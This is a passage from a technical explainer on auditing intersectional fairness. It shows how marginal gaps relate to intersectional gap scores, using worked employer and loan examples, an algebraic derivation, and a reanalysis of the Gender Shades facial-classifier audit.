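| Summary | Smallest cell at 0.35 | Smallest cell at 0.45 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
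| Marginal average | 0.022 | 0.033 | +0.011 |
| Intersectional average | 0.050 | 0.100 | +0.050 |
| Intersectional maximum | 0.100 | 0.200 | +0.100 |
| Intersectional variance | 0.001 | 0.006 | +0.005 |

The marginal average changes little here because the affected cell is small. If all four cells had the same size and the same illness rate, the affected cell would contain half of the relevant patients in each of its marginal groups, and the marginal average would also rise by 0.05. The simulation therefore shows a weighting problem, which is separate from the cancellation of opposite gaps in the loan example.

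The choice of base metric matters in this simulation too. Wastvedt and colleagues raised the smallest cell's false negative rate by changing how often treatment prevented illness in that cell. But the false negative rate calculated from recorded outcomes stayed at 20% in all four cells, so an auditor using that rate would have found no disparity, even after splitting the patients by both attributes.

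The marginal average also gives more weight to attributes with more values, because it counts every pair of groups once. Researchers studying a real COVID-19 risk model used two age groups and three racial groups. Race would contribute three gaps to the marginal average and age only one, although most of the disparity they found was between older and younger patients. An auditor can weight attributes equally by averaging the gaps within each attribute first and then across attributes.

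For the COVID-19 model, the researchers compared the three intersectional summaries with the values obtained after randomly reassigning the patients' age and race labels. The average and the maximum showed more disparity than the researchers' tolerance of 0.1 allowed, but the variance did not. However, the variance is in squared units. A variance of 0.1 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.32 among the gaps, so a tolerance of 0.1 is much looser for the variance than for the average.

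### Gaps inside each group of the other attribute

Computing the race gap separately for women and men keeps opposite gaps from cancelling. Germino, Moniz and Chawla (2025), in *Intersectional Divergence*, did this for models that predict a number instead of a category. Their base metric was the mean absolute error, the average size of the difference between the predicted and the true value.

The researchers trained models on three American data sets. LSAC contains law students' records, NLSY is a national survey that follows people over time, and COMPAS contains criminal defendants' scores from a commercial tool for predicting reoffending. They divided people into two groups, white people and everyone else, except in NLSY, where the first group was everyone who was neither Black nor Hispanic. The table shows how much larger the model's error was for the first group than for the second. A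 negative number means it was smaller.

| Data set | Predicted quantity | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAC | Undergraduate grades | −14.1% | −16.3% | −12.8% |
| NLSY | Income | +26.8% | +48.6% | −3.3% |
| COMPAS | Reoffending score | +1.0% | −1.4% | +13.9% |

On the COMPAS data, the overall race gap in error is close to zero. But among women, the error is 13.9% larger for white women than for non-white women, and among men it is larger for non-white men. The women's gap has little effect on the overall figure because the data contain far more men. The error is 0.252 for non-white women and 0.294 for non-white men, and the average across both groups is 0.286, much closer to the men's value.

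The change of sign depends on a very small difference among men, 0.290 against 0.294, and the published comparison gives no margins of error. The large gap among women is better evidence that the overall figure doesn't describe both sexes well. The NLSY gap also changes sign, though Germino and colleagues describe it only as shrinking from 48.6% among men to 3.3% among women. In the LSAC data, by contrast, the overall gap describes both sexes reasonably well.

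These gaps compare the size of the errors, not their direction. A larger error for white women could come from predicted scores that are too high, too low or both, so the table does not show which women the model would favour in a decision.

Within-group gaps reveal the loan classifier's disparity because its race gap is 1 among women and −1 among men. An auditor who averages the two gaps needs to take their absolute values first, or the result is zero again.

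Within-group gaps on one attribute do not measure gaps on the other. The lender that accepts every man and rejects every woman has a race gap of 0 among both women and men. To find the gender disparity, the auditor also has to compute the gender gap within each race. The two race gaps and two gender gaps cover four of the six pairs of cells. In the other two pairs, the cells differ on both attributes, and one of these pairs can have the largest gap. For the employer, the largest within-group gap is 0.30, but the gap between Black women and white men is 0.40.

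Adding signed gaps recovers the missing pairs without more data. The race gap among women (0.30) plus the gender gap among white applicants (0.10) gives the 0.40. A report that publishes only absolute gaps, or only the largest gap on each attribute, may not allow this calculation.

When Germino and colleagues later ranked fairness methods, they pooled each single-attribute measure by averaging it over the attributes. This can hide disparities within subgroups. In their own results on the COMPAS data, the race gap that enters such an average is close to zero, although the race gap among women is large.

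### The interaction contrast

The interaction contrast measures whether the gap on one attribute depends on the other attribute. The result is the same whichever attribute comes first. For the employer, the race gap is 0.30 among women and 0.20 among men, a difference of 0.10. The gender gap is 0.20 among Black applicants and 0.10 among white applicants, also a difference of 0.10.

The gaps must keep their signs when one is subtracted from the other. For the loan classifier, the signed gaps give 1 − (−1) = 2, the largest contrast possible when rates lie between 0 and 1. Absolute gaps would give 1 − 1 = 0, the score for no interaction.

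The contrast also divides the gap between white men and Black women into three parts:

WM − BW = (WM − BM) + (WM − WW) + contrast

0.40 = 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.10

The first part is the race gap among men and the second is the gender gap among white applicants. If the two gaps added up, Black women would be 0.30 behind white men. They are 0.40 behind, so a quarter of the gap is more than addition predicts.

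When the employer selects 30% of Black women, the contrast is zero, but Black women still have the lowest selection rate. The contrast is therefore a poor measure of how unequal a system is. According to Rahul and colleagues, many audits identify intersectional bias by checking whether a combined group fares worse than each group defined by one of its attributes. Black women meet this condition even though the contrast is zero, so the condition is a poor test for interaction.

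A nonzero contrast also does not show which cell causes it. The employer's contrast would disappear if the rate for either Black women or white men rose by 10 points, or if the rate for either Black men or white women fell by 10 points. Deciding which cell is responsible requires a judgement about which rates are normal.

Rahul and colleagues use a related quantity for single cells, which they also call the standard interaction contrast. It is the cell's value minus the averages for its two marginal groups plus the overall average. If the employer's four cells count equally, the value for Black women is 0.20 − 0.30 − 0.35 + 0.425 = −0.025. In a two-by-two table with equally weighted cells, all four values are a quarter of the contrast in size, two positive and two negative. An interaction of 2.5 points in an audit that uses this quantity can therefore be the same as an interaction of 10 points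 in an audit that uses the contrast.

Whether two attributes interact can depend on whether disparities are measured as differences or ratios, so a claim that they do or do not interact is incomplete without the scale. If the employer selects 30% of Black women, the race gap is 20 points for both sexes, but the ratio of the Black rate to the white rate is 0.60 among women and 0.67 among men, so the relative disparity is larger among women. If the employer instead selected 33.3% of Black women, the ratios would be equal, but the contrast would be −0.033.

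In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) looked for interactions of this kind in five open language models. They gave the models conversations that contained cues about the user, such as cultural references, but did not state the user's race, gender or age. Each conversation ended with a request for five films, and the researchers measured the share of recommended films that matched a stereotype of the user's group.

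With Llama 3 8B, replacing white cues with Black cues raised the share of race-stereotyped films by 0.26 when the conversation also contained female cues and by 0.10 when it contained male cues. The contrast between these increases was 0.168 before rounding. Such results were rare, with only 12 of 405 contrasts across all models, attribute pairs and outcomes remaining statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. With 50 conversations per condition, the study could also have missed small interactions.

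When an attribute has more than two values, researchers usually test the contrasts between them together. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports such tests for chatbots that rated the résumés of Black, Hispanic and white candidates. For well-qualified candidates in human resources, two versions of Gemini showed a gender gap that varied with race (p = 0.023 and p = 0.029). The tests were exploratory and used the ordinary 5% threshold, so with this many models, some results would fall below it by chance.

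*Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found no evidence of an interaction in six models that scored job advertisements from the perspective of a recruiter or a job seeker. The gender gap was at most 0.16 points on a ten-point scale within every racial group, while the gaps between racial groups were substantial. Tests of whether the gender gap differed between racial groups gave p = 0.62 for inclusive advertisements and p = 0.21 for advertisements with coded exclusionary language. For these models, the race gap accounts for most of the disparity. The interaction contrast is zero whenever the race gap is the same for women and men, however large that gap is, so a lack of evidence for an interaction does not show equal treatment.

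### Balancing one attribute and measuring the other

People who try to make image generators more balanced face a different question. If they equalise the number of women and men in the images, does the mix of ages or ethnicities improve or get worse? Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Connect*, built a tool, BiasConnect, to estimate the answer before anyone changes the generator. For the effect of gender on ethnicity in pictures of doctors, it works as follows:

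1. The generator produces 48 images from the original prompt, which mentions neither gender nor ethnicity.
2. It produces 48 more from each "counterfactual" prompt. One prompt asks for a male doctor and the other for a female doctor.
3. A second model answers multiple-choice questions about every image, such as which gender and which ethnicity the person appears to have.
4. A chi-squared test checks whether the mix of ethnicities differs between the male and female images. The tool keeps the pair of attributes only if the p-value is below 0.0001.
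5. The tool measures how far the ethnic mix of the original images is from a target. The researchers used equal shares as the target, but a user can choose another, such as the mix in the real population.
6. It combines the male and female images in equal numbers and measures the distance from the target again.
7. The sensitivity score is the distance in step 5 minus the distance in step 6. A positive score means that balancing gender also improves the ethnic mix, and a negative score means that it makes the mix worse.

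The distance is the Wasserstein distance, the least amount of moving needed to turn one distribution into the other. The amount increases with both the share moved and how far it is moved. With two groups coded 0 and 1, it is the difference between a group's actual share and its target share. With more groups, it also depends on how far apart the groups are, which is natural for age bands but arbitrary for ethnicities.

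Stable Diffusion 3.5, for example, showed most South Asian athletes as men, so balancing ethnicity made the gender mix worse (a score of −0.198). For librarians, informal clothes appeared with happy faces and formal clothes with serious ones, so varying the clothes also varied the emotions (a score of +0.115).

A simplified version of the score shows what it responds to. Suppose there are two genders and two races, and women in the counterfactual images have the same racial mix as women in the original images, and likewise for men. Let w be the share of women in the original images, b₁ the share of Black people among the women and b₂ the share among the men. Balancing gender then changes the overall share of Black people by:

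(0.5 − w) × (b₁ − b₂)

The change is zero if women and men have the same racial mix, or if the original images already contain equal numbers of women and men. A generator that shows only Black men and white women, in equal numbers, therefore scores 0 even though race and gender are completely linked. The chi-squared test in step 4 would detect this link. A revised version of the paper, Shukla, Chinchure and colleagues' *Mitigate One, Skew Another?* (2025), omits the test and relies on the sensitivity score alone.

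An unbalanced generator can also score 0. If it shows only white people whatever gender the prompt specifies, balancing gender leaves the racial mix just as unequal.

Unlike the interaction contrast, the score also depends on the direction of the comparison. For the employer, balancing race among the people selected moves the gender mix 0.046 further from an equal split, but balancing gender moves the racial mix only 0.003 further. Balancing race requires a much larger change because Black people are only 12% of those selected, while women are already 44%.

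Shukla and colleagues checked the scores against the effects of ITI-GEN, an existing method for balancing a generator's output. The overall correlation between predicted and observed effects was +0.69, which means the predictions account for about half of the variation in the observed effects. Among the occupations listed, the correlation ranged from +0.40 for pharmacists to +0.997 for nurses, but the figure for nurses is weak evidence because it rests on only five linked pairs of attributes found by the tool. The revised version of the paper puts the scores on a scale from −1 to 1 and reports an overall correlation of +0.65.

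The same team also used ITI-GEN to measure how often balancing one attribute harms another. For 26 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4, they balanced eight attributes one at a time, including gender, age, ethnicity, clothing, emotion and setting. Balancing usually improved the chosen attribute, but other attributes got worse in over 29% of cases. The seriousness of this depends on the size of the changes, because a new set of images will differ a little from the old one even if balancing has no side effects. In *Fair Generation without Unfair Distortions*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) also describe such side effects as a frequent problem, which they call "attribute entanglement".

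The scores are fairly stable when the number of images falls moderately. Removing 16 of the 48 images per prompt changed them by 8%, but removing 40 changed them by 79%. Errors in reading the images matter more, since replacing 10% of the second model's answers with wrong ones changed the scores by 17.3%.

In the revised paper, Shukla and colleagues use the scores to decide which attribute to balance next. Their method, InterMit, balances the attribute expected to give the largest overall improvement and repeats until the remaining bias falls below a threshold. It reached a bias of 0.33 in 2.38 steps on average, compared with 0.52 in 3.15 steps for existing techniques.

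The bias score in that comparison is a weighted average of each attribute's distance from its target, so it is a pooled marginal measure. It would be 0 for a generator that showed only Black men and white women in equal numbers. InterMit's prompts make that outcome unlikely because they request every combination of the attributes InterMit has balanced, but if the generator ignored part of a prompt, the score would not detect it.

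## How marginal gaps determine the intersectional score for two attributes

For two binary attributes, the two marginal gaps and the size of the interaction between the attributes determine the mean absolute difference between the four cells. The smallest of these three numbers has no effect on the score, so when the interaction is the smallest, an auditor can compute the score from the marginal gaps alone.

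The derivation below is not from a published source, but it needs only basic algebra. The related paper *Bounding and Approximating Intersectional Fairness through Marginal Fairness* (2022) treats the attributes as random variables. It identifies conditions under which marginal data determine intersectional fairness exactly, and proves probabilistic bounds based on how independent the attributes are.

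### Three ways to pair four cells

The employer selects 20% of Black women (BW), 40% of Black men (BM), 50% of white women (WW) and 60% of white men (WM). If every cell counts equally, regardless of size, the rate for women is the plain average of the rates for Black women and white women, and the rate for men is calculated the same way. The gender gap is then 0.15, compared with 0.12 using the employer's actual group sizes.

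Four cells can form two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a gap between the averages of the pairs.

| Split | Average of one pair | Average of the other | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | BW and WW: 0.35 | BM and WM: 0.50 | A = 0.15 |
| Race | BW and BM: 0.30 | WW and WM: 0.55 | B = 0.25 |
| Interaction | BW and WM: 0.40 | BM and WW: 0.45 | C = 0.05 |

A and B are the marginal gaps. C is half the absolute value of the interaction contrast, which is 0.10 for this employer.

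The derivation needs the signs of these gaps. Let m be the average of the four rates. Let a be the men's average minus the women's, b the white average minus the Black average, and c the average for BW and WM minus the average for BM and WW. A, B and C are the absolute values of a, b and c. The four rates are then:

WM = m + a/2 + b/2 + c/2

WW = m − a/2 + b/2 − c/2

BM = m + a/2 − b/2 − c/2

BW = m − a/2 − b/2 + c/2

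For the employer, m = 0.425, a = 0.15, b = 0.25 and c = −0.05, so the last line gives 0.425 − 0.075 − 0.125 − 0.025 = 0.20. Subtracting the lines in pairs gives the six differences between cells.

| Pair | Difference | Employer |
|---|---|---|
| WM − BM | b + c | 0.20 |
| WW − BW | b − c | 0.30 |
| WM − WW | a + c | 0.10 |
| BM − BW | a − c | 0.20 |
| WM − BW | a + b | 0.40 |
| BM − WW | a − b | −0.10 |

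The differences come in twos, such as b + c and b − c. Ignoring signs, one of the two equals the larger number plus the smaller, and the other equals the larger minus the smaller. Together they make twice the larger number, and the smaller one drops out. The six absolute differences therefore add up to 2 max(A,B) + 2 max(A,C) + 2 max(B,C), and dividing by the six pairs gives the mean absolute difference:

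D = [max(A,B) + max(A,C) + max(B,C)]/3

Now sort A, B and C from largest to smallest and call them x, y and z. The largest wins two of the three comparisons and the middle one wins the third, so:

D = (2x + y)/3

The maximum gap, R, is the largest of the six absolute differences, which is the sum of the two largest numbers:

R = x + y

For the employer, D = (2 × 0.25 + 0.15)/3 = 0.217 and R = 0.25 + 0.15 = 0.40. These match the values computed directly from the cells.

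### What the marginal gaps settle

The formula is symmetric in A, B and C, so the loan classifier (C = 1, A = B = 0) gets the same score as the lender that accepts all men and no women (A = 1, B = C = 0).

Neither formula includes z, so the smallest number can change without changing either score. Suppose the employer's marginal gaps stay at 0.15 and 0.25 while C grows from 0.05 to 0.15. The rates become 0.15 for Black women, 0.45 for Black men and 0.55 for both white groups. Black women's rate has fallen by a quarter, but the mean absolute difference is still 0.217 and the maximum gap is still 0.40. Increasing C further would raise both scores, because C would then be larger than the gender gap.

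When the interaction, C, is the smallest of the three numbers, the maximum gap is the sum of the marginal gaps, A + B. This is a useful check on papers that report both single-attribute and intersectional gaps. *APFEx* (2025), for example, defines the largest difference in selection rates separately for each attribute and again across intersectional groups. With two binary attributes and equally weighted cells, the intersectional gap can exceed A + B only if C is larger than A or B.

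Under the same condition, the mean absolute difference is close to the average of the marginal gaps:

D = (A + B)/2 + |A − B|/6

The extra term is small, but it can change the order in which two systems rank. Suppose neither system has any interaction between the attributes. The first has gaps of 0.20 on both attributes, so its average gap and mean absolute difference are both 0.20. The second has gaps of 0.30 and 0.08, which give it a lower average gap, 0.19, but a higher mean absolute difference, 0.227. The order changes because the mean absolute difference gives the larger gap twice the weight of the smaller one, while the average weights them equally. The maximum gap ranks the systems in the same order as the average here, at 0.40 for the first and 0.38 for the second.

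If the size of the interaction, C, is unknown, the marginal gaps still give a lower bound on the score. Increasing C never lowers the mean absolute difference, so the score is at least (2 × the larger marginal gap + the smaller)/3. The upper bound is much looser. Two rates cannot differ by more than 1, so C is at most 1 minus the larger marginal gap. If the larger gap is at most 0.5, the score can reach (2 − the larger gap)/3.

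For the employer, the lowest possible intersectional score is 0.217 and the highest is 0.583. A second employer could reach the highest score by selecting 60% of Black women, no Black men, 10% of white women and all white men. It would still select 35% of women, 50% of men, 30% of Black applicants and 55% of white applicants, so an auditor with only those four marginal rates could not tell the two employers apart.

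An auditor who knows the marginal rates needs the rate for only one cell to reconstruct the whole table, provided that the marginal rates weight the cells equally. For example, if Black applicants average 30% and the rate for Black women is 20%, the rate for Black men must be 40%. The other two cells follow in the same way.

In one common pattern, the marginal gaps alone determine the score. When one cell differs from three identical ones by an amount r, both marginal gaps and the interaction equal r/2. The mean absolute difference is then r/2 and the maximum gap is r. The marginal gaps are a poor guide to the score only when the interaction is much larger than the smaller marginal gap, as in the loan example.

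### Gender Shades

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. They built a set of 1,270 portraits of members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Finland, Iceland and Sweden. A dermatologist assigned the definitive skin types on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, and the researchers called types I to III "lighter" and types IV to VI "darker". They labelled each person female or male based on name, title and appearance. In April and May 2017, they ran the portraits through classifiers from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++.

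The table gives the error rates in per cent.

| | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of portraits | 21.3 | 25.0 | 23.3 | 30.3 |
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| IBM | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |
| Face++ | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |

All three classifiers did worst on darker women, who supplied between 61% and 72% of each classifier's errors.

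*Gender Shades* defines its error rate as one minus the positive predictive value, which would normally mean, for example, the share of faces labelled female that belong to men. The published numbers instead fit the share of each group's faces that the classifier got wrong. If IBM's classifier was wrong about 34.7% of darker women and 12.0% of darker men, then women made up 82.3% of the darker faces it labelled female. The paper reports 82.3% for darker women as the true positive rate rather than the positive predictive value, so it seems to have swapped the two terms. This doesn't affect the comparison between groups, because the published error rates are the ones an auditor would want.

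With the four cells weighted equally, Microsoft's gender gap is (20.8 + 1.7)/2 − (6.0 + 0.0)/2 = 8.25 percentage points. Its skin-type gap is (20.8 + 6.0)/2 − (1.7 + 0.0)/2 = 12.55 points. The skin-type gap is 19.1 points among women and 6.0 among men, so the interaction contrast is 13.1 and C is 6.55. The mean absolute difference is therefore (2 × 12.55 + 8.25)/3 = 11.12 points. The next table repeats the calculation for the other classifiers. Its last column changes one of Face++'s error rates, for a reason explained below.

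| Percentage points | Microsoft | IBM | Face++ | Face++, lighter women at 9.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender gap (A) | 8.25 | 14.75 | 19.50 | 21.25 |
| Skin-type gap (B) | 12.55 | 19.65 | 14.20 | 12.45 |
| Half the interaction contrast (C) | 6.55 | 7.95 | 14.30 | 12.55 |
| Average of A and B | 10.40 | 17.20 | 16.85 | 16.85 |
| Mean absolute difference | 11.12 | 18.02 | 17.77 | 18.35 |
| Maximum gap | 20.80 | 34.40 | 33.80 | 33.80 |

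In the published error rates, Face++ has the largest gender gap, but IBM ranks worst on the skin-type gap, the average of the two gaps, the mean absolute difference and the maximum gap. An auditor who checked only gender would therefore single out a different company from one who compared the cells. Averaging the two marginal gaps would rank the companies in the same order as the intersectional score.

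For Microsoft and IBM, the interaction is the smallest of the three numbers, so the marginal gaps give the exact score. For Face++, the interaction is slightly larger than the skin-type gap (14.30 versus 14.20), so ignoring it would give a score of 17.73 instead of 17.77. The marginal gaps work so well because all three classifiers roughly fit the pattern of one badly treated cell and three better-treated ones.

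The order of IBM and Face++ is much less certain than it appears in the table. Their scores differ by only 0.25 points, and two more mistakes by Face++ on its roughly 270 darker women would reverse the order. The Face++ figures are also inconsistent. The paper gives an error rate of 4.7% for lighter faces overall, but the rates of 6.0% for lighter women and 0.8% for lighter men would average 4.7% only if women made up three quarters of the lighter faces. They make up about 43%.

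The published Face++ error rates for all women (21.3%) and for all faces (10.0%) are also too high to be consistent with a 6.0% rate for lighter women. The three totals imply a rate between 9.2% and 9.8% for this group. The last column uses 9.5%, which raises the mean absolute difference to 18.35. Face++ is then worse than IBM, as it would be with any rate above 7.5%.

More errors on lighter women widen the gender gap and narrow the skin-type gap by equal amounts, so the average of the two marginal gaps doesn't change and still ranks IBM worst. The mean absolute difference rises because it gives more weight to the gender gap, which is the larger of the two for Face++. The apparent agreement between the average and the intersectional score may therefore be due to a misprint. Microsoft has the lowest mean absolute difference with either figure.

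*Gender Shades* also reports results for the 437 South African portraits alone, to check whether differences in image quality between countries explained the gaps. Microsoft's classifier misclassified 23.8% of the darker women in these portraits and made no other errors. A, B and C are therefore all 11.9 points, and so is the mean absolute difference. The scores for IBM and Face++ are 17.2 and 18.1, so Face++ is again the worst. Only 6.2% of these portraits show lighter women, about 27 people, so weighting the groups equally gives this small group a lot of influence.

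### What the companies did next

These classifiers are now mainly of historical interest. Microsoft announced an updated version in June 2018 and said it had cut error rates for people with darker skin by up to 20 times. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test on the products available in August 2018. All three companies had released new versions within seven months of the original audit, and the error rate for darker women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points.

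Each percentage point cut from the error rate for darker women lowers the mean absolute difference by half a point, as long as they remain the worst-classified group. Raji and Buolamwini found similar problems at two companies that the first audit had not covered. Amazon's classifier misclassified 31.4% of darker women, compared with 8.7% of people overall, and Kairos's misclassified 22.5%, compared with 6.6% overall.

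IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software in June 2020 (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). Three years later, it signed a contract with the British government for a biometrics platform that includes face matching (Wilding, *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*). IBM denied that this conflicted with its earlier commitment. Matching a face against a database is a different task from guessing gender, so the 2017 error rates are weak evidence of how accurate the newer system is.

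In June 2022, Microsoft stopped offering gender detection to new customers and gave existing customers a year to stop using it, citing the risk of stereotyping and discrimination. Its documentation still lists gender as a retired capability in 2026. Face++ continues to advertise gender analysis on its *Face Attributes* product page.

Large gaps persist in some other gender classifiers. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* (2026) tested three classifiers on faces from the image generator Stable Diffusion. On faces from version 3.5, InsightFace and DeepFace were both 58.5% accurate for Black women, their lowest accuracy for any group. The third, FairFace, was at least 95.5% accurate for women of every racial group. Some of the errors could come from the generator, which may draw a face that does not clearly match the requested gender.

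General-purpose models that accept images can also do this task. *Reliability Challenges in Diffusion Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports gender gaps in accuracy of 1.0 to 3.2 points on tightly cropped photographs for three models that generate text one word at a time. These gaps did not all favor the same gender. Models that generate text by diffusion, refining many words at once, had much larger and more variable gaps.

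### Assumptions behind the formula

The derivation requires each attribute to have exactly two values. The four resulting cells can then be described by their overall average and three independent gaps, A, B and C. With two genders and the seven racial groups in the FairFace photographs, there are 14 cells and 13 independent gaps: one for gender, six for race and six for their interaction. A single number C can no longer describe the interaction, and the cancellation in the derivation no longer occurs.

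The cells must also count equally in both the intersectional score and the marginal gaps. Published marginal rates usually count people equally instead, which gives larger cells more influence. This makes little difference for IBM in *Gender Shades*, where putting the published gaps of 14.7 points for gender and 19.2 for skin type into the formula gives 17.7 instead of 18.0. The weighting matters much more in the simulation by Wastvedt and colleagues, where one cell held only 4% of the population, so unequal groups need separate treatment.

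The formula applies to differences, not ratios. Taking logarithms turns ratios into differences, so the algebra still works for the logarithms of the cell rates, but the gaps it uses are no longer the ordinary marginal gaps. For the employer, the ratio between white men and Black women is 0.60/0.20 = 3. With equally weighted cells, the marginal ratios are 0.50/0.35 = 1.43 for gender and 0.55/0.30 = 1.83 for race. Their product is 2.62, so multiplying the marginal ratios does not recover the largest ratio between cells, even though adding the marginal differences recovers the largest difference.

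Foulds and colleagues proved that a differential fairness guarantee for the intersectional cells also holds for the marginal groups, but that does not let an auditor infer the intersectional score from marginal results.

The ranking of the 2017 classifiers also depends on whether error rates are compared by differences or ratios. The highest error rate is about 49 times the lowest for Face++ and 116 times for IBM. Microsoft's ratio is infinite because its classifier made no errors on lighter men, so it would rank worst by ratio even though it made the fewest errors on darker women. IBM's ratio is also unstable, because an error rate of 0.3% among about 385 lighter men amounts to a single mistake.

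## What can be guaranteed with unequal groups and more attributes

The formula in the previous section requires two-valued attributes and equally weighted cells. Even when neither condition holds, no marginal gap can exceed the maximum gap between cells.

Each marginal rate is a weighted average of cell rates, so it lies between the lowest and highest cell rates, whatever the cell sizes. The gap between any two marginal rates therefore cannot exceed the gap between those two cell rates.

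The argument works for any number of attributes. Filippi, Zannone and Koshiyama (2023) proved in *Intersectional Fairness* that the maximum gap never increases when an auditor drops an attribute from the group definitions. If an auditor with ten binary attributes finds no gap above 0.05 among the 1,024 cells, the same limit holds for all 59,048 groups that the attributes can define, including partial combinations such as Black women of all ages.

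An auditor who has only marginal results can use the guarantee in reverse to find a lower bound on the largest gap between cells. If the gender gap is 0.12, at least two cells must differ by 0.12 or more. The gender gap sets no upper limit on that difference, as the loan classifier shows.

### Ratios and reversed gaps

The same reasoning applies to ratios, since every marginal rate lies within the range of the cell rates. Foulds and colleagues proved this result for differential fairness, the largest log ratio between any two groups' rates across all outcomes. They illustrated it with a hypothetical university, using admission figures taken from a well-known comparison of kidney stone treatments.

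| | Gender A | Gender B | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| All | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | |

The differential fairness score is 1.511 for the four combinations of gender and race, 0.867 for race alone and 0.233 for gender alone. The highest score comes from rejection rates, since the university rejects 31.3% of applicants of gender B and race 2 but 6.9% of those of gender A and race 1.

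The guarantee limits the size of a marginal gap but not its direction. Applicants of gender A are admitted at a higher rate than those of gender B within each race, but at a lower rate overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, happens because 77% of gender B applicants belong to race 1, which has the higher admission rate, compared with 25% of gender A applicants.

*Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems* (Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues, 2019) extended the result to true and false positive rates. Only the weights change, so for true positive rates each cell is weighted by its number of qualified members instead of all its members. *Fair Without Leveling Down* (2023) proves the same property for a newer intersectional measure.

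### Measures without the guarantee

The guarantee holds only if the audit includes every cell. Suppose an employer selects half the people in every cell large enough to report and nobody in the smaller cells, which together contain 30% of the women and none of the men. The reported cells show no gap, but the selection rate is 35% for women overall and 50% for men. *Doubly-Regressing Approach for Subgroup Fairness* (2025) gives sparse cells as a reason to check marginal groups separately, even after an intersectional audit.

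Size-weighted subgroup unfairness also lacks the guarantee. It multiplies each group's distance from the overall rate by the group's share of the population. Suppose half of all applicants are women, and an auditor divides women and men into 16 equal cells each. The employer selects 40% of every female cell and 60% of every male cell, so the overall rate is 50%. Each cell scores 0.1 × 1/32, or about 0.003, but women as a whole score 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05. Foulds and colleagues point out that an auditor who uses this measure has to list the larger groups explicitly.

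The argument also fails for base metrics that are not averages over people. One example is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a risk score is higher for a randomly chosen positive case than for a randomly chosen negative one.

Suppose a credit model gives Black women a score of 0.4 if they will repay and 0.3 if they will not. White women get 0.8 and 0.7, and men of both races get 0.8 and 0.3. The AUC is 1 in every cell, because people who will repay always score higher than people in the same cell who will not. Among all women, however, Black women who will repay score lower than white women who will not. If the four groups of women (Black and white, repaying and not repaying) are equally large, the model misorders a quarter of the pairs of one woman who will repay and one who will not, so the AUC is 0.75 for women and 1 for men. The gender gap in AUC is therefore 0.25,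 even though the maximum gap between cells is 0.

*The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification* (2019) splits the overall AUC into comparisons within groups and comparisons across groups. Each cell's AUC includes only the comparisons within that cell. The overall AUC can be higher than the AUC of any part. In an artificial map data set in *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025), one variable has an AUC of 0.73 for the whole map but 0.47 and 0.50 in its two regions, about what guessing would achieve.

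### Marginal gaps larger than the mean absolute difference

The mean absolute difference does not have the guarantee either, because pairs with small gaps can lower the average. Even with equally weighted cells, it can be smaller than the larger marginal gap. For example, the lender that accepts all men and no women has a gender gap of 1 but an intersectional score of 0.67. With two binary attributes and equal weights, though, the score is always at least the average of the two marginal gaps, by the formula in the previous section.

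That assurance also fails when the cells are unequal. Suppose an employer selects 80% of men and 20% of women, whatever their race. There are two race groups of 500 applicants each, one 90% men and the other 10% men.

| | Men | Women | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 0.8 (450 people) | 0.2 (50 people) | 0.74 |
| Race 2 | 0.8 (50 people) | 0.2 (450 people) | 0.26 |
| All | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The gender gap is 0.6 and the race gap is 0.48. Four of the six pairs of cells have a gap of 0.6 and the other two have none, so the intersectional score, which is the mean absolute difference, is 4 × 0.6/6 = 0.4. Both marginal gaps are larger than this score.

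Race makes no difference among men or among women, but there is still a race gap because race and gender are correlated. Its size is the gender gap multiplied by the difference in the share of men: 0.6 × (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.48. If the two race groups had the same share of men, the race gap would disappear.

In general, a race gap combines the difference in gender mix with the race gaps inside each gender:

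race gap = (s₁ − s₂) × (gender gap in race 2) + s₁ × (race gap among men) + (1 − s₁) × (race gap among women)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the shares of men in races 1 and 2. The gender gap is the men's rate minus the women's, and each race gap is the rate for race 1 minus the rate for race 2. An auditor can swap the two attributes to explain a gender gap instead. For the university, the difference in racial mix raises gender B's lead by 10.5 percentage points and the gaps within each race reduce it by 5.9, leaving an overall lead of 4.6 points.

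Whether such a gap matters depends on the purpose of the audit. An auditor who wants to know whether the employer treats similar people differently by race would compare people of the same gender and find no difference. But the employer selects 74% of one race and 26% of the other, and an audit that reported only the mean absolute difference between cells would not show this.

A weaker limit still holds. With K cells, the mean absolute difference is at least 2/K times the maximum gap, so a marginal gap can be at most K/2 times the mean absolute difference. This factor is 2 for four cells but 16 for 32 cells, which is too large to be much use.

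A different weighting restores the full guarantee. The score becomes the average absolute difference between the group rates of two people drawn at random, where the same person or group can come up twice. For the employer, this gives 0.30 for the cells, 0.30 for gender and 0.24 for race. A marginal score cannot exceed the score for the cells, because the difference between two averages cannot exceed the average difference between their members. However, small groups have little influence on the score.

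### When marginal ratios can be multiplied

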